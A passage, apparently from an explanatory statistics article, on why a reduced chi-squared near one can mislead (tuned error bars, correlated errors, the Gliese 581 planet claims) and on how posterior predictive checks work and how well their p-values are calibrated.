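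Hibbard, Rapetti and colleagues (2023) chose it for this reason in *Fitting and Comparing Galactic Foreground Models for Unbiased 21-cm Cosmology*. Radio astronomers looking for a faint signal from hydrogen in the early universe must first subtract emission from our own galaxy, which is at least ten thousand times stronger. Hibbard and colleagues fitted seven models of that emission to simulated spectra with 93 frequency channels. Five-parameter polynomials failed, with p-values below one in a million, and six-parameter polynomials passed, with p-values of 0.4. The rule is useful for screening out bad models in this way, but Hibbard and colleagues also prefer models with higher p-values, such as a nine-parameter polynomial with 0.67. That preference is harder to defend, because a true model is no more likely to produce a p-value near 0.67 than one near 0.4. A model whose residuals had a regular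 ripple across the channels could also pass, as long as their overall spread was right.

### Error bars chosen to fit

In some fields, nobody knows the size of the errors in advance. Astronomers use exploding stars called type Ia supernovae to measure cosmic distances, because they all reach nearly the same peak brightness. The stars still differ by more than the measurement errors can explain, so analysts add an "intrinsic scatter" to the error bars:

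σ² = σ²(measurement) + σ²(intrinsic)

No theory predicts the second term, the intrinsic scatter, so analysts have set it to whatever value makes chi-squared equal to one per degree of freedom. As March and colleagues point out, the standard model of cosmology then satisfies the rule by construction. If the measurement errors are 0.10 magnitudes (the astronomers' unit of brightness) and the residuals scatter by 0.20, an intrinsic scatter of 0.17 satisfies the rule whether the extra scatter comes from the stars or from a mistaken model of cosmic expansion.

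Many astronomers now estimate the unknown scatter along with the model's other parameters. For example, *Detection and characterization of the temperate super-earth Gliese 48 b* (2026) includes an extra scatter of 2.53 metres per second in a star's velocities. Estimating the scatter is an improvement, because uncertainty about it then carries over into the uncertainty about the other parameters. But it doesn't restore the chi-squared test, since the fitted scatter still grows to cover whatever the model leaves unexplained. To check the model, the analyst needs an independent estimate of the scatter or a pattern that extra scatter can't imitate, such as a drift in supernova residuals from nearby stars to distant ones.

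The rule can also mislead when each error bar is estimated from a few repeated readings, because chi-squared then comes out too high on average, even for a correct model. Suppose that every data point is the average of five readings and that its error bar comes from their scatter. When the five happen to agree closely, the error bar comes out too small, and the residual, measured in error bars, can become very large. These residuals follow Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose variance is 4/(4 − 2) = 2, so a correct model with its true parameter values would average a chi-squared of 2 per data point instead of 1. With 21 readings per point, the average falls to 1.11.

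### Errors that move together

Correlated errors can make a bad fit look perfect. For example, eleven readings from a badly calibrated ruler might have errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.5. If the analyst ignores the correlation and estimates the length by taking the mean, the shared error drops out of the residuals. Chi-squared should then average 5, rather than the 10 expected from ten degrees of freedom. A chi-squared of 10 would therefore be a perfect fit according to the rule, but the true p-value would be 0.03.

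When the analyst knows all the correlations, a more general chi-squared that includes them brings the expected value back to N − P for a linear model. This requires inverting the covariance matrix, the table of the errors' variances and correlations. A matrix estimated from too few samples often has no reliable inverse. Bruno and Sommer met this problem in lattice QCD, which calculates the effects of the strong nuclear force by computer simulation on a grid of points. Physicists there often ignore the correlations when fitting, as in the ruler example, and Bruno and Sommer show how to judge such a fit afterwards. If C is the covariance matrix after dividing each measurement by its error, and H is the hat matrix that turns data into fitted values, then

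E[χ²ₘᵢₙ] = tr[C(I − H)]

When the errors are independent, C is the identity matrix and the formula gives N − P again. For the eleven readings it gives 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5. Because the formula uses C rather than its inverse, small mistakes in the estimated correlations affect the result much less.

The p-value takes a short simulation. Minimised chi-squared behaves like the sum

λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + …

where the z's are independent standard normal numbers and the λ's are the positive eigenvalues of C^½(I − H)C^½, which measure how much scatter remains in each independent direction. In an ordinary fit with independent errors they all equal one. The analyst draws about a thousand sets of z's and counts how often the sum reaches the observed chi-squared, which gives the p-value to within about 0.01.

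Bruno and Sommer tried the method on a simplified theory with a known answer. The ordinary reduced chi-squared was useless for fits that ignored the correlations, because every fit met the usual criterion. Their p-value separated good fits from bad ones. By that measure, some fits were acceptable at more than 1.5 times the expected chi-squared, because a few large λ's can make the sum vary widely even with many data points. But in six of ten trials, a fit with an acceptable p-value got one of its two parameters wrong by 30% to 50%, which was more than two standard deviations.

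Another approach is to resample the data. *Bootstrap-determined p-values in Lattice QCD* (2024) develops this method for simulations with only a few hundred samples, where successive samples may be correlated. Physicists studying the decay of particles called kaons have used it to judge fits for which the conventional p-value was unavailable.

### The planets of Gliese 581

Several of these problems arose in the search for planets around Gliese 581, a small red star about 20 light years away. An orbiting planet pulls its star back and forth, which astronomers can detect as a regular change in the star's velocity. By 2009 they had reported four planets, named b, c, d and e. Vogt and colleagues then combined 122 velocities from the Keck telescope with 119 from the HARPS instrument and announced two more, f with an orbit of 433 days and g with an orbit of about 37 days. Planet g attracted wide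 attention because its reported orbit lay in the star's habitable zone, where a rocky planet could have liquid water.

Vogt and colleagues fitted circular orbits, adding one planet at a time. Andrae and colleagues later applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the residuals from each number of planets:

| Planets | Free parameters | Reduced chi-squared | Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
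| 1 | 5 | 8.426 | 8.71 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2 | 8 | 4.931 | 2.97 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3 | 11 | 4.207 | 2.51 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 14 | 3.463 | 1.28 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 17 | 2.991 | 1.47 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 20 | 2.506 | 6.97 × 10⁻⁸ |

Reduced chi-squared improves with every added planet, but the p-value is highest for four. This is weak evidence for four planets over six, although Andrae and colleagues took it as strong. All six p-values in the table are so small that the test rejects every model, and the ratio of two tiny p-values doesn't measure how much better one model is than another. Andrae and colleagues also took the orbits from the six-planet solution, apparently without refitting them for the smaller models, and used the original error bars, with no allowance for the star's own velocity noise, or "jitter". Even a model with the right number of planets could therefore have failed the test. Andrae and colleagues suggested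 that the real orbits were elliptical, but Vogt and colleagues had already tried elliptical orbits and found no significant improvement.

The six-planet model had a reduced chi-squared of 2.5, about sixteen standard deviations above one. Vogt and colleagues noted that including 1.4 metres per second of jitter in the error bars would bring it down to 1.0. Tuomi (2011), in *Bayesian re-analysis of the radial velocities of Gliese 581*, objected that they had chosen this value only because it did this. Vogt and colleagues had also estimated a jitter of 1.9 metres per second from the star's magnetic activity. With that figure, the four-planet model would have had a reduced chi-squared of roughly one, judging by the scatter of its residuals. The rule could therefore support either four planets or six, depending on the jitter assumed.

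Tuomi left the jitter free, estimated it at 1.89 metres per second, and compared the models by their posterior probabilities. The model with five planets including f had a probability of 98%, the four-planet and six-planet models had 1% each, and the model with five planets including g had less than 0.1%. Tuomi still settled on four planets, because a fifth had to make the model at least 150 times more probable and did not. Gregory (2011), in *Bayesian Re-analysis of the Gliese 581 Exoplanet System*, also left the jitter free and found reliable evidence in the combined data for only planets b and c.

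These comparisons ranked models with different numbers of planets, but they all treated the jitter as independent from one measurement to the next. In *The impact of red noise in radial velocity planet searches* (2012), the astronomer Roman Baluev instead allowed for red noise, in which neighbouring measurements tend to err in the same direction. The significance of even the established planet d then fell to about two standard deviations. The discoverers of planet g continued to defend it in *GJ 581 update* (2012), with a revised orbit of about 32 days.

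Robertson, Mahadevan and colleagues (2014), in *Stellar Activity Masquerading as Planets in the Habitable Zone*, found a physical source for the correlated noise. They tracked the star's magnetic activity using light from hydrogen in its atmosphere, and found that the star rotates about once every 130 days. Planet d's supposed orbit of 66 days is about half of that, and g's is close to a quarter. Active regions on a rotating star can make its measured velocity vary at these fractions of the rotation period. After they corrected for the activity, d's signal fell to 1.5 standard deviations and g's disappeared, while the signals of c and e grew stronger. They concluded that g's signal was left over from the star's activity after astronomers had fitted a circular orbit to d.

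Critics objected to correcting for activity before fitting the planets, and Robertson's team agreed in *Response to Comment on "Stellar activity masquerading as planets"* (2015) that fitting both together would be ideal. In *The CARMENES search for exoplanets around M dwarfs*, von Stauffenberg, Trifonov and colleagues (2024) fitted both together to newer data. They confirmed planets b, c and e and attributed d's signal to the star. Astronomers had by then also abandoned f and g, so three of the six planets in the 2010 model remain.

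### A cheap alarm, and a way to recalibrate it

The chi-squared rule correctly indicated a problem with the six-planet model of Gliese 581. The reduced chi-squared of 2.5 meant that the model or its error bars left something out, and both left out stellar activity. Adjusting the jitter to lower the reduced chi-squared removed this sign of the problem.

The best argument for keeping the rule is that it takes one line of arithmetic and needs neither a rival model nor a prior, and that a very high value almost always has a cause worth finding. Bruno and Sommer defend it modestly, calling a value near one a "first good indication" when there are many more data points than parameters, but they base the decision to accept a fit on the p-value.

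When the standard p-value is unreliable, the analyst can replace it by simulation:

1. Fit the model to the real data and calculate chi-squared.
2. Simulate a new data set from the fitted model, including any correlations between the errors.
3. Fit the model to the simulated data in exactly the same way, with the same priors and the same search over frequencies, and calculate chi-squared again.
4. Repeat this many times, and find the share of simulated values at least as high as the real one.

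The analyst doesn't have to count degrees of freedom, because refitting the model to each simulated dataset lets it fit noise there just as it did in the real data. The analyst can also replace chi-squared with the largest residual, to look for local misfits, or with the correlation between neighbouring residuals, to look for patterns in time. The method takes more computing, especially for small p-values. A thousand simulations determine a p-value near 0.05 to within about 0.007, but can't distinguish a p-value of one in a hundred thousand from one in a million.

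Simulation can't correct a test for tuned error bars, because the simulated data contain the same tuned scatter. If an analyst had simulated the six-planet model with 1.4 metres per second of independent jitter, its chi-squared would have looked ordinary. Checking the order of the residuals would have been more likely to expose the problem. The simulation procedure also generates every data set from the best-fitting parameter values, as if they were known exactly.

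## How does a posterior predictive check work?

A posterior predictive check simulates data from many parameter values drawn from the posterior distribution, instead of only the best-fitting ones, so the uncertainty about the parameters carries over into the simulated data. The idea, according to the software guide *Graphical posterior predictive checks using the bayesplot package* (Gabry, 2026), is that a model that fits well should be able to generate data much like the data already observed. The check has four steps:

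1. Draw a value of the parameters, θ, from the posterior.
2. Use it to simulate a replicated data set, y*, as if the experiment were run again.
3. Calculate a test quantity T, such as the number of switches in a record of coin tosses, for the replicated data.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and see where the real value, T(y), falls among the replicated ones.

The share of replicated data sets at least as extreme as the real data is the posterior predictive p-value. If θ were known, the ordinary p-value would be

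p(y, θ) = P[T(y*) ≥ T(y) | θ]

This usually depends on θ, which nobody knows, so the check averages it over the posterior:

p(y) = P[T(y*) ≥ T(y) | y] = ∫ p(y, θ) p(θ | y) dθ

If low values of T are the suspicious ones, the inequality is reversed.

### Switches and heads in the twenty tosses

For the twenty tosses, the model with independent tosses and a uniform prior has a posterior proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)¹³. If a draw from it is 0.42, the analyst simulates twenty independent tosses of a coin that lands heads 42% of the time. Over many draws, the replicated records average 8.4 switches. The real record has three, and only 2.9% of replicated records have three or fewer.

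This p-value of 0.029 is about thirteen times the 0.0022 that a fair coin gives for the same three switches, because the posterior still allows for heavily biased coins, and a record with very few heads can't have many switches. One head in twenty tosses, for example, allows at most two. About 9% of all the replicated records have three heads or fewer, but among those with three or fewer switches, the share is about 85%.

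As with Pearson's test, checking the number of heads reveals nothing once the model has been fitted to that number. Seven or more heads appear in 59% of replicated records, so the real record looks typical, but it would have looked typical with any number of heads. If all twenty tosses had been heads, the posterior would have moved close to θ = 1, and 51% of replicated records would also have had twenty heads.

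The switch check is more decisive with more data. In *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking*, Nalborczyk applies it to 90 appointments for a psychology experiment, of which participants kept 55. The record switches between presence and absence 28 times, while 10,000 replicated records average 42 switches, and the p-value is 0.007. Nalborczyk attributes the difference to attendance varying with the time of day, with more absences early, late and around lunch.

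### A brain scan with uncountable degrees of freedom

The modern form of the check grew out of a problem in medical imaging. In positron emission tomography, a ring of detectors around the head counts gamma rays from a radioactive substance in the brain, and a computer reconstructs an image of where the substance has collected. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, describe a scan with 22,464 bins, one for each combination of detector positions. A typical scan records about six million gamma rays. The count in each bin should follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so

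χ² = Σ (yₙ − θₙ)² / θₙ

where yₙ is the count in bin n and θₙ the count that the image predicts.

The image can't contain negative amounts of the substance. Without that constraint, infinitely many images would reproduce the counts exactly, but the best image that satisfied it had a chi-squared of about 30,000. A true model would give about 22,464, with a standard deviation of 212, even if fitting the image had used up no degrees of freedom. The actual value was more than 35 standard deviations higher, so something was clearly wrong. Gelman and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including errors in the description of the scanner, counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, and the division of a continuous image into pixels.

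The fit is harder to judge once researchers have corrected the worst faults. Suppose that chi-squared falls to 22,000. If the image uses up no degrees of freedom, that is about two standard deviations below the expected value. If it uses up 1,000, the expected value is 21,464, and 22,000 has a p-value of about 0.005. Subtracting the number of parameters from the number of data points doesn't give the degrees of freedom, because the image has more pixels than there are bins and the result would be negative. Requiring that no pixel be negative removes some of the image's freedom, but how much depends on which pixels are held at zero, and these differ from scan to scan.

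Gelman worked on this problem in 1988 as a doctoral student. In his blog post *Posterior predictive checking is for non-Bayesians too!* (2026), he recalls looking for an equivalent number of degrees of freedom and deciding to average the distribution of chi-squared over the posterior. His supervisor, Donald Rubin, recognised this as an instance of a check he had defined in 1984, according to *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (Gelman, 2014). Irwin Guttman had introduced the basic idea in 1967. When Gelman presented the method around 1991, Bayesians objected to the chi-squared tests and wanted Bayes factors, while non-Bayesians objected to the posterior. Several journals rejected the paper before *Statistica Sinica* published it in 1996.

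### Why a discrepancy needs no count of degrees of freedom

Rubin's check used quantities calculated from the data alone. The 1996 paper extended it to discrepancies, measures of misfit D(y, θ) that may also depend on the unknown parameters. For each draw of θ, the analyst calculates the discrepancy twice, once for the real data and once for the replicated data. The p-value is the share of draws in which the replicated data fit no better:

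p(y) = P[D(y*, θ) ≥ D(y, θ) | y]

A posterior predictive check that uses chi-squared as the discrepancy doesn't require counting degrees of freedom, because it compares the real and replicated data with the same θ rather than each with its own best fit. For any given θ, the replicated chi-squared averages N, the number of data points, however complicated the model is. The real chi-squared is higher than its minimum by an amount that depends on how far the posterior spreads around the best fit. A more flexible model generally has a wider posterior, so this increase automatically allows for its flexibility.

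The three ruler readings of 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 cm, each with an error of 0.1 cm, illustrate the adjustment. At the best-fitting length of 10.1 cm, their chi-squared is 2, which is also the expected value with two degrees of freedom. With a flat prior, the posterior for the length is centred on 10.1 cm and has a standard deviation of 0.058 cm. For a draw of 10.15 cm, the real readings have a chi-squared of 2.75. Averaged over all draws, chi-squared is 3 for both the real and the replicated readings, so the real value matches the expected one in the posterior predictive check, as it does in the ordinary test.

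In a linear model with k parameters and a flat prior, the check adds k to both sides in the same way, but the two methods still give different p-values. For the ruler readings, the ordinary p-value is 0.37 and the posterior predictive p-value is 0.43, because drawing the length at random adds scatter to the comparison. With many parameters, this scatter can make the check much less likely to detect a poor fit.

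Gelman and colleagues applied the full procedure to life-insurance records of how many customers died at each age from 35 to 64. Their model assumed that the death rate rises ever more steeply with age. Estimating 30 death rates from 30 data points would leave no degrees of freedom, yet the best fit had a chi-squared of 29.3. About four numbers are enough to describe the best-fitting curve, which suggests 26 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.30. Simulating from the best fit and refitting each time gave a p-value of 0.16. Simulating from posterior draws and refitting gave 0.10, and using chi-squared as a discrepancy, without refitting, gave 0.063. All four p-values are above the usual 5% threshold for rejecting the model, but guessing the degrees of freedom made the fit look much better than the simulations did.

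### Prior and posterior predictive checks

Replicated data come from an imaginary repeat of the experiment, and the analyst has to decide what stays the same in it. In a posterior predictive check, the parameters keep whatever values produced the real data, and the posterior expresses the uncertainty about them. In the prior predictive check that the statistician George Box proposed in 1980, each replication gets new parameter values from the prior. The two distributions of replicated data are

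p(y*) = ∫ p(y* | θ) p(θ) dθ (prior)

p(y* | y) = ∫ p(y* | θ) p(θ | y) dθ (posterior)

In a trial of ten drugs, a posterior predictive check can simulate new results for the same ten drugs, while a prior predictive check simulates results for ten new ones. Princeton University's lecture notes quote Rubin's view that researchers may care only about how well the model fits the drugs they studied.

Box's check tests the prior along with the rest of the model, which can be a nuisance when the prior is deliberately vague. Gelman and colleagues give the example of 100 normally distributed values with a standard deviation of one, whose average is 5.1 and whose largest is 8.1. The prior allows the true mean to be anywhere between −100,000 and 100,000. In the posterior predictive check, 15% of replicated data sets have a larger maximum, so 8.1 is a little high but unsurprising. In the prior predictive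 check, nearly every replicated maximum is in the thousands or tens of thousands, so 8.1 looks far too low. The prior has almost no effect on the estimated mean, but it determines the result of Box's check. If the prior is so vague that it doesn't total one, Box's check isn't defined.

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland argues that a posterior predictive check can hide serious errors for the same reason. He and Gelman disagreed about an example with a measurement of 500. Suppose that the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 and that the prior for the true value is normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. In a prior predictive check, the measurement is five standard deviations from the mean, with a p-value of about three in ten million. The posterior is centered very close to 500, so the posterior predictive p-value is about 0.49. Greenland would suspect a recording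 error or a badly mistaken prior, and would want to know about it before combining the prior with the data. Gelman replies that the posterior is fine for predicting further measurements of the same thing.

Gelman is right if the measurement is sound, but the posterior predictive check can't establish that it is. So Greenland's suggestion to report both checks is a good one whenever the prior contains real information. Many analysts now also run prior predictive checks before looking at the data. Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, part of the manual for a widely used Bayesian program, recommends looking for extreme values in the simulated data, which can show that a prior is too strong, too weak or in the wrong place.

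For the twenty tosses, the prior predictive check is the weaker of the two. A uniform prior makes heavily biased coins common, and those coins rarely switch, so three switches look ordinary. The result also depends on which features of the record the replications preserve. Gelman and colleagues call these auxiliary statistics. Here are four versions of the switch check:

| Fixed in every replication | Source of θ | Share with three or fewer switches |
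|---|---|---|
| Twenty tosses | Prior | 0.23 |
| Twenty tosses | Posterior | 0.029 |
| Tossing stops at the thirteenth tail | Posterior | 0.071 |
| Seven heads and thirteen tails | Not needed | 0.0021 |

The third version assumes that the experimenter planned to stop at the thirteenth tail, which fits the record because the last toss is a tail. The likelihood is still proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)¹³, so the posterior is unchanged, but the replicated records now vary in length and the p-value more than doubles. Gelman's general point in *Answering two questions, one about Bayesian post-selection inference* is that estimating θ requires only the likelihood and the prior, but checking the model also requires a full description of how the data arose.

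Fixing the numbers of heads and tails reduces the check to shuffling the record, which excludes records with hardly any heads. Of the results in the table, this one gives by far the clearest evidence of clustering.

### Choosing a test quantity

A useful test quantity measures something that matters for the analyst's purpose and that the model could still get wrong after fitting. The number of switches meets both conditions for someone who wants to predict the next toss.

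Gabry's guide shows how much the result depends on the choice of test quantity, using counts of cockroaches trapped in 262 city apartments. The traps caught none in 36% of the apartments. Gabry first fits a Poisson model, and almost none of its replicated data sets contain a single zero. A negative binomial model, which allows the counts to vary more widely, gets the share of zeros about right but sometimes predicts far too many roaches. For one apartment where the traps caught 153, its 90% interval runs from 0 to about 2,058. The Poisson model does better when the test quantity is the largest count. Checking only the zeros would have revealed no problem with the negative binomial model.

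Gelman and colleagues recommend standard measures of overall fit, such as chi-squared, together with quantities that reflect the purpose of the analysis. In an example they cite from *Bayesian Data Analysis*, the aim is to estimate a population total from a random sample. Some reasonable-looking models, including the log-normal, reproduce the sample total badly and also estimate the population total poorly. The same models can estimate the population median very well, so whether the failed check matters depends on which of the two the analyst needs.

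Discrepancies that involve θ are also sensitive to a strong prior. In a study of temperament in 93 infants, Gelman and colleagues tested a model with two groups, inhibited and uninhibited children. The model passed with a p-value of 0.74, but the p-value dropped to nearly zero when they gave it a strong prior that described two quite different groups. A misfit measured from the best-fitting parameters would have been much less sensitive to the mistaken prior, because those parameters can move away from it. Comparing the two kinds of check may therefore suggest whether a misfit comes from the prior or the rest of the model, although Gelman and colleagues caution that this needs further study.

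One set of replicated data can be used for any number of test quantities. Gelman and colleagues see no need to adjust the p-values for the number tried, because they are checking different aspects of the same model. This is reasonable for an analyst who wants a list of faults to repair, but it would be a mistake to try twenty quantities and reject the model on the lowest p-value, since even a true model will probably look odd on at least one of them. The p-value of 0.029 for the switches deserves similar caution if the analyst decided to count them only after noticing the long runs.

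### What plots add

A p-value measures how often replicated data are as extreme as the real data, but not where the two differ or by how much. Gelman and colleagues plotted the real death rates from the insurance records with nine replicated sets. At the oldest ages, most of the replicated rates were higher than the real ones, a pattern that the p-value of 0.063 did not show. The researchers thought the company had probably turned away older people in poor health, so death rates among its customers did not keep rising more steeply with age.

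A recommended way to check a discrepancy is to plot its value for the replicated data against its value for the real data, with one point for each draw of θ. The share of points above the diagonal is the p-value, and the points' distance from the diagonal shows the size of the misfit.

Such plots are now routine. Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, treat them as part of a repeated cycle of building, fitting and checking models. They are also used outside Bayesian statistics. Gelman notes in the 2026 post that the software package "performance" produces posterior predictive checks for non-Bayesian models, and that the 2021 article describing it has more than 2,500 citations.

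The wrong plot can still hide a misfit. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* that students and experienced modellers often use popular plots that are useless for their kind of data. One common plot shows the real and replicated data as smooth curves, which can blur a sharp limit, a sudden step or a pile-up of identical values. Säilynoja and colleagues therefore recommend smooth curves only when the data are smooth or take many distinct values. For other continuous data, they prefer a plot of about 100 dots, each standing for 1% of the observations. For counts, they plot the observed frequency of each value against the range the model predicts, on a square-root scale that makes rare values easier to see.

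Säilynoja and colleagues also recommend a plot that doesn't depend on smoothing. For each observation, the analyst finds the predicted probability of a value at or below it. If the predictions are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the plot includes a band showing how much unevenness chance would produce. Predictions look too good when the model was fitted to the observation being predicted, so they predict each observation from a fit to all the others. A computational shortcut usually avoids refitting the model each time.

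Bar charts of the two outcomes are almost always useless for checking a model of yes/no data, because even a model with one parameter can match the proportions perfectly. For example, when predicting which apartments have any roaches, the bar charts look equally good for a negative binomial model and for a model that gives every apartment the same probability.

One recommended check is a calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies. For example, roaches should turn up in about 80% of the apartments that the model gives an 80% chance of having them. The plot shows that the uniform model doesn't distinguish between apartments, and that the negative binomial model's predictions are underconfident for apartments without roaches. A version of the negative binomial model with an extra component for zeros passes the check.

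Even a calibration plot would miss the clustering in the twenty tosses. The model gives every toss a 36% chance of heads, so the plot has only one point, and that point is almost right because 35% of the tosses were heads. To see the clustering, the analyst needs a display that preserves the order of the tosses, such as the real record printed above a few replicated ones.

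## Are posterior predictive p-values too forgiving?

A posterior predictive check uses the same data twice, first to estimate the parameters and then to test the fitted model. Estimation moves the parameters towards values that make the data look ordinary, so the p-value tends to be closer to one half than it should be. A p-value of 0.2 can therefore be stronger evidence against a model than it looks.

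Statisticians call a p-value calibrated if it follows a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 when the model is true. A calibrated p-value falls below 0.05 in 5% of experiments with a true model. A p-value that falls below 0.05 less often than that is conservative, and an analyst who uses the usual thresholds with it will keep some bad models.

### A p-value that can't fall below 0.116

*P Values for Composite Null Models* (Bayarri and Berger, 2000) gives a simple case in which the check fails completely. Under the model, n measurements come from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown variance. The test quantity is the distance of the sample mean, x̄, from zero.

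Because the model fixes the mean at zero, any distance from zero counts as scatter. The estimate of the variance is therefore the average squared measurement, s² + x̄², where s² is the average squared distance from the sample mean. With the usual vague prior, the mean of a replicated data set follows Student's t-distribution with n degrees of freedom, after dividing by √[(s² + x̄²)/n]. The p-value is therefore

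p = P(|tₙ| ≥ √n × |x̄| / √(s² + x̄²))

The fraction |x̄| / √(s² + x̄²) can't exceed one, because the denominator includes x̄². The p-value therefore can't fall below P(|tₙ| ≥ √n), where tₙ has a t-distribution with n degrees of freedom. With four observations, this minimum is P(|t₄| ≥ 2) = 0.116.

Suppose the four measurements are 9.9, 10.0, 10.0 and 10.1. An ordinary t-test of whether the mean is zero gives a p-value of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, but the posterior predictive p-value is 0.116. If the true mean is two standard deviations from zero, the posterior predictive check never rejects the model at the 5% level with four observations, whereas the t-test rejects it in about three-quarters of experiments.

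The lower limit shrinks as data accumulate, to 0.050 with six observations and 0.010 with ten. But Bayarri and Berger point out that many real models have few observations for each parameter. Simulating from the best-fitting variance alone lowers the limit for four observations to 0.046 but doesn't solve the problem.

The effect is milder for the twenty tosses. Their three switches had a posterior predictive p-value of 0.029, compared with 164/77,520, or 0.002, when the number of heads was fixed at seven. If all seven heads had come first, there would have been only one switch, and the posterior predictive p-value would have been 0.0036. The p-value with seven heads fixed would have been 0.00003, because only two of the 77,520 arrangements have a single switch.

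### Meng's bound

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in 1994 that a posterior predictive p-value can also be too strict, but only within a limit. If the prior and the model are both right, the p-value is at or below α in at most a proportion 2α of experiments. For example, it can be 0.05 or less in up to 10% of experiments.

The proof starts from the fact that the ordinary p-value, calculated with the true parameters, is uniformly distributed. The posterior predictive p-value is the average of this p-value over the posterior. Suppose the posterior predictive p-value is α or less in a fraction w of experiments. The ordinary p-value must then average α or less in those experiments. Because it is uniformly distributed, its average over any fraction w of experiments is at least w/2. So w/2 can't exceed α, and w can't exceed 2α.

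Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson (2015) show in *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* that some checks reach this limit. If two parameter values stay equally plausible whatever the data, and their ordinary p-values average 0.05 whenever either is below 0.1 (for example, 0.02 and 0.08), then the posterior predictive p-value will be exactly 0.05 in 10% of experiments. Such cases need a special arrangement, though the paper also discusses an application in cyber-security. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson find no limit in the other direction, because an analyst can construct a check whose p-values are as close to one half as desired.

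### What happens with large samples

More data don't necessarily cure the problem. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000), in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, studied test quantities that are approximately normal in large samples. They found that the posterior predictive p-value is calibrated if the expected value of the test quantity doesn't depend on the unknown parameters. Otherwise the p-value behaves like

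p = 1 − Φ(τZ), with τ² = (1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²)

where Z is a standard normal number, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the test quantity and the parameter estimate. If ρ is zero, τ is one and the p-value is uniform. As ρ approaches one, τ shrinks to zero and every p-value approaches one half.

Their formulas give the following results at a 5% threshold. The third column shows the posterior predictive check's power, or chance of rejecting a false model, when a calibrated test of the same quantity would have 80% power. The last column shows how much more data the check would need to reach 80%.

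| Correlation ρ | True models rejected | Power | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 80% | 1 × |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 64% | 1.4 × |
| 0.7 | 0.25% | 37% | 2.2 × |
| 0.9 | 0.00002% | 0.5% | 5.7 × |

The formula can also convert a posterior predictive p-value into a calibrated one. A value of 0.25 is unremarkable if ρ is zero, but if ρ is 0.9, a true model would produce a value that low less than 2% of the time. Robins and colleagues observe that analysts rarely report this correlation, so readers can't do the conversion.

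*Bayesian Data Analysis*, for example, tests whether Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light from 1882 are lopsided by comparing how far the 6th and 61st, in order of size, lie from the estimated mean. It got a p-value of 0.26 from 200 simulations and concluded that chance could easily explain the asymmetry. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, used a million simulations and got 0.208. They objected that nobody could tell whether 0.208 was surprising without knowing what p-values a true model would give. For this test quantity ρ is about 0.78, so the large-sample formula turns 0.208 into a calibrated p-value of about 0.05.

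The number of switches in the coin record has the same defect. Its expected value in twenty tosses is 38θ(1 − θ), which depends on θ, the unknown chance of heads. A fair coin is the exception, because the expected number of switches peaks at θ = 1/2 and barely changes if the estimate of θ is slightly wrong.

### Gelman's two examples

Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, argues that a p-value near one half is often the right answer. A p-value of 0.4 means that, under the model, there is a 40% chance that the test quantity will be higher in a replicated data set than in the real one. This probability statement is valid even if the p-value would not be uniformly distributed over many experiments.

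Gelman's first example is the measurement of 500 from his exchange with Greenland. Its posterior predictive p-value was about 0.49 and would fall to 0.025 only if the measurement were above 28,000, so in practice the check never rejects the model.

Gelman considers this correct, because the posterior predicts the mean well. Recalibrating the p-value to give it a uniform distribution would make it depend on the prior's standard deviation, which hardly affects the predictions. If that standard deviation were 50 instead of 100, the recalibrated p-value would be about 10⁻²³. If it were 5,000, the p-value would be 0.46, although the posterior would be almost the same.

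In Gelman's second example, the posterior predictive p-value is useless. An analyst wants to know whether 1,000 values, modeled as normal, are skewed, but 990 of them are missing. The analyst simulates the missing values from the fitted model and calculates the skewness of the completed data. Since 99% of the completed data comes from the model, it will nearly always look like the replicated data, even if the ten observed values are badly skewed. Recalibration would work here, and so would testing only the ten observed values. Gelman advises against test quantities that depend heavily on imputed data or unknown parameters.

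The first example is a good defence of the check when the fitted model predicts well, but it doesn't cover Bayarri and Berger's case, where the predictions are terrible. After measurements of 9.9, 10.0, 10.0 and 10.1, the fitted model predicts further values typically about 10 away from zero, half of them negative. The sample mean is a poor way to detect this. Meng instead divides the sample mean by s, the scatter around it, and the posterior predictive p-value then equals that of the ordinary t-test.

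### Choosing a better test quantity

Robins and colleagues generalise this remedy. They subtract from the test quantity its expected value under the fitted model, and do the same for each replicated data set, using the model fitted to that data set. The adjusted quantity has an expected value near zero whatever the parameters are, so its p-value is calibrated in large samples. For the coin, the adjusted quantity would be the number of switches minus the number expected given that record's share of heads. The real record has 3 switches, compared with an expected 8.6.

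The adjustment is easy for coin tosses but can take a lot of computation for a complicated model, because the analyst has to refit the model to every replicated data set. Robins and colleagues suggest approximations that avoid the refitting, but these require derivatives and variances that may also be hard to calculate.

Some standard test quantities need no adjustment. Shen (2025), in *Asymptotic well-calibration of the posterior predictive p-value*, proves this for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the observed distribution of the data and the fitted one. In simulations with a gamma distribution, a common model for positive quantities, the p-values were close to uniform with as few as ten observations and a reasonable prior. With a badly chosen prior, they were too low in small samples when the test used posterior means to estimate the parameters, but not when it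 used maximum likelihood. When the gamma model left out the effect of a second variable, a test designed for that effect had the most power, but it was insensitive to other faults that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov check detected.

### Taking the test quantity out of the fit

Bayarri and Berger prefer to keep the test quantity and change the posterior. Their partial posterior predictive p-value removes the information that the test quantity, t, has already contributed:

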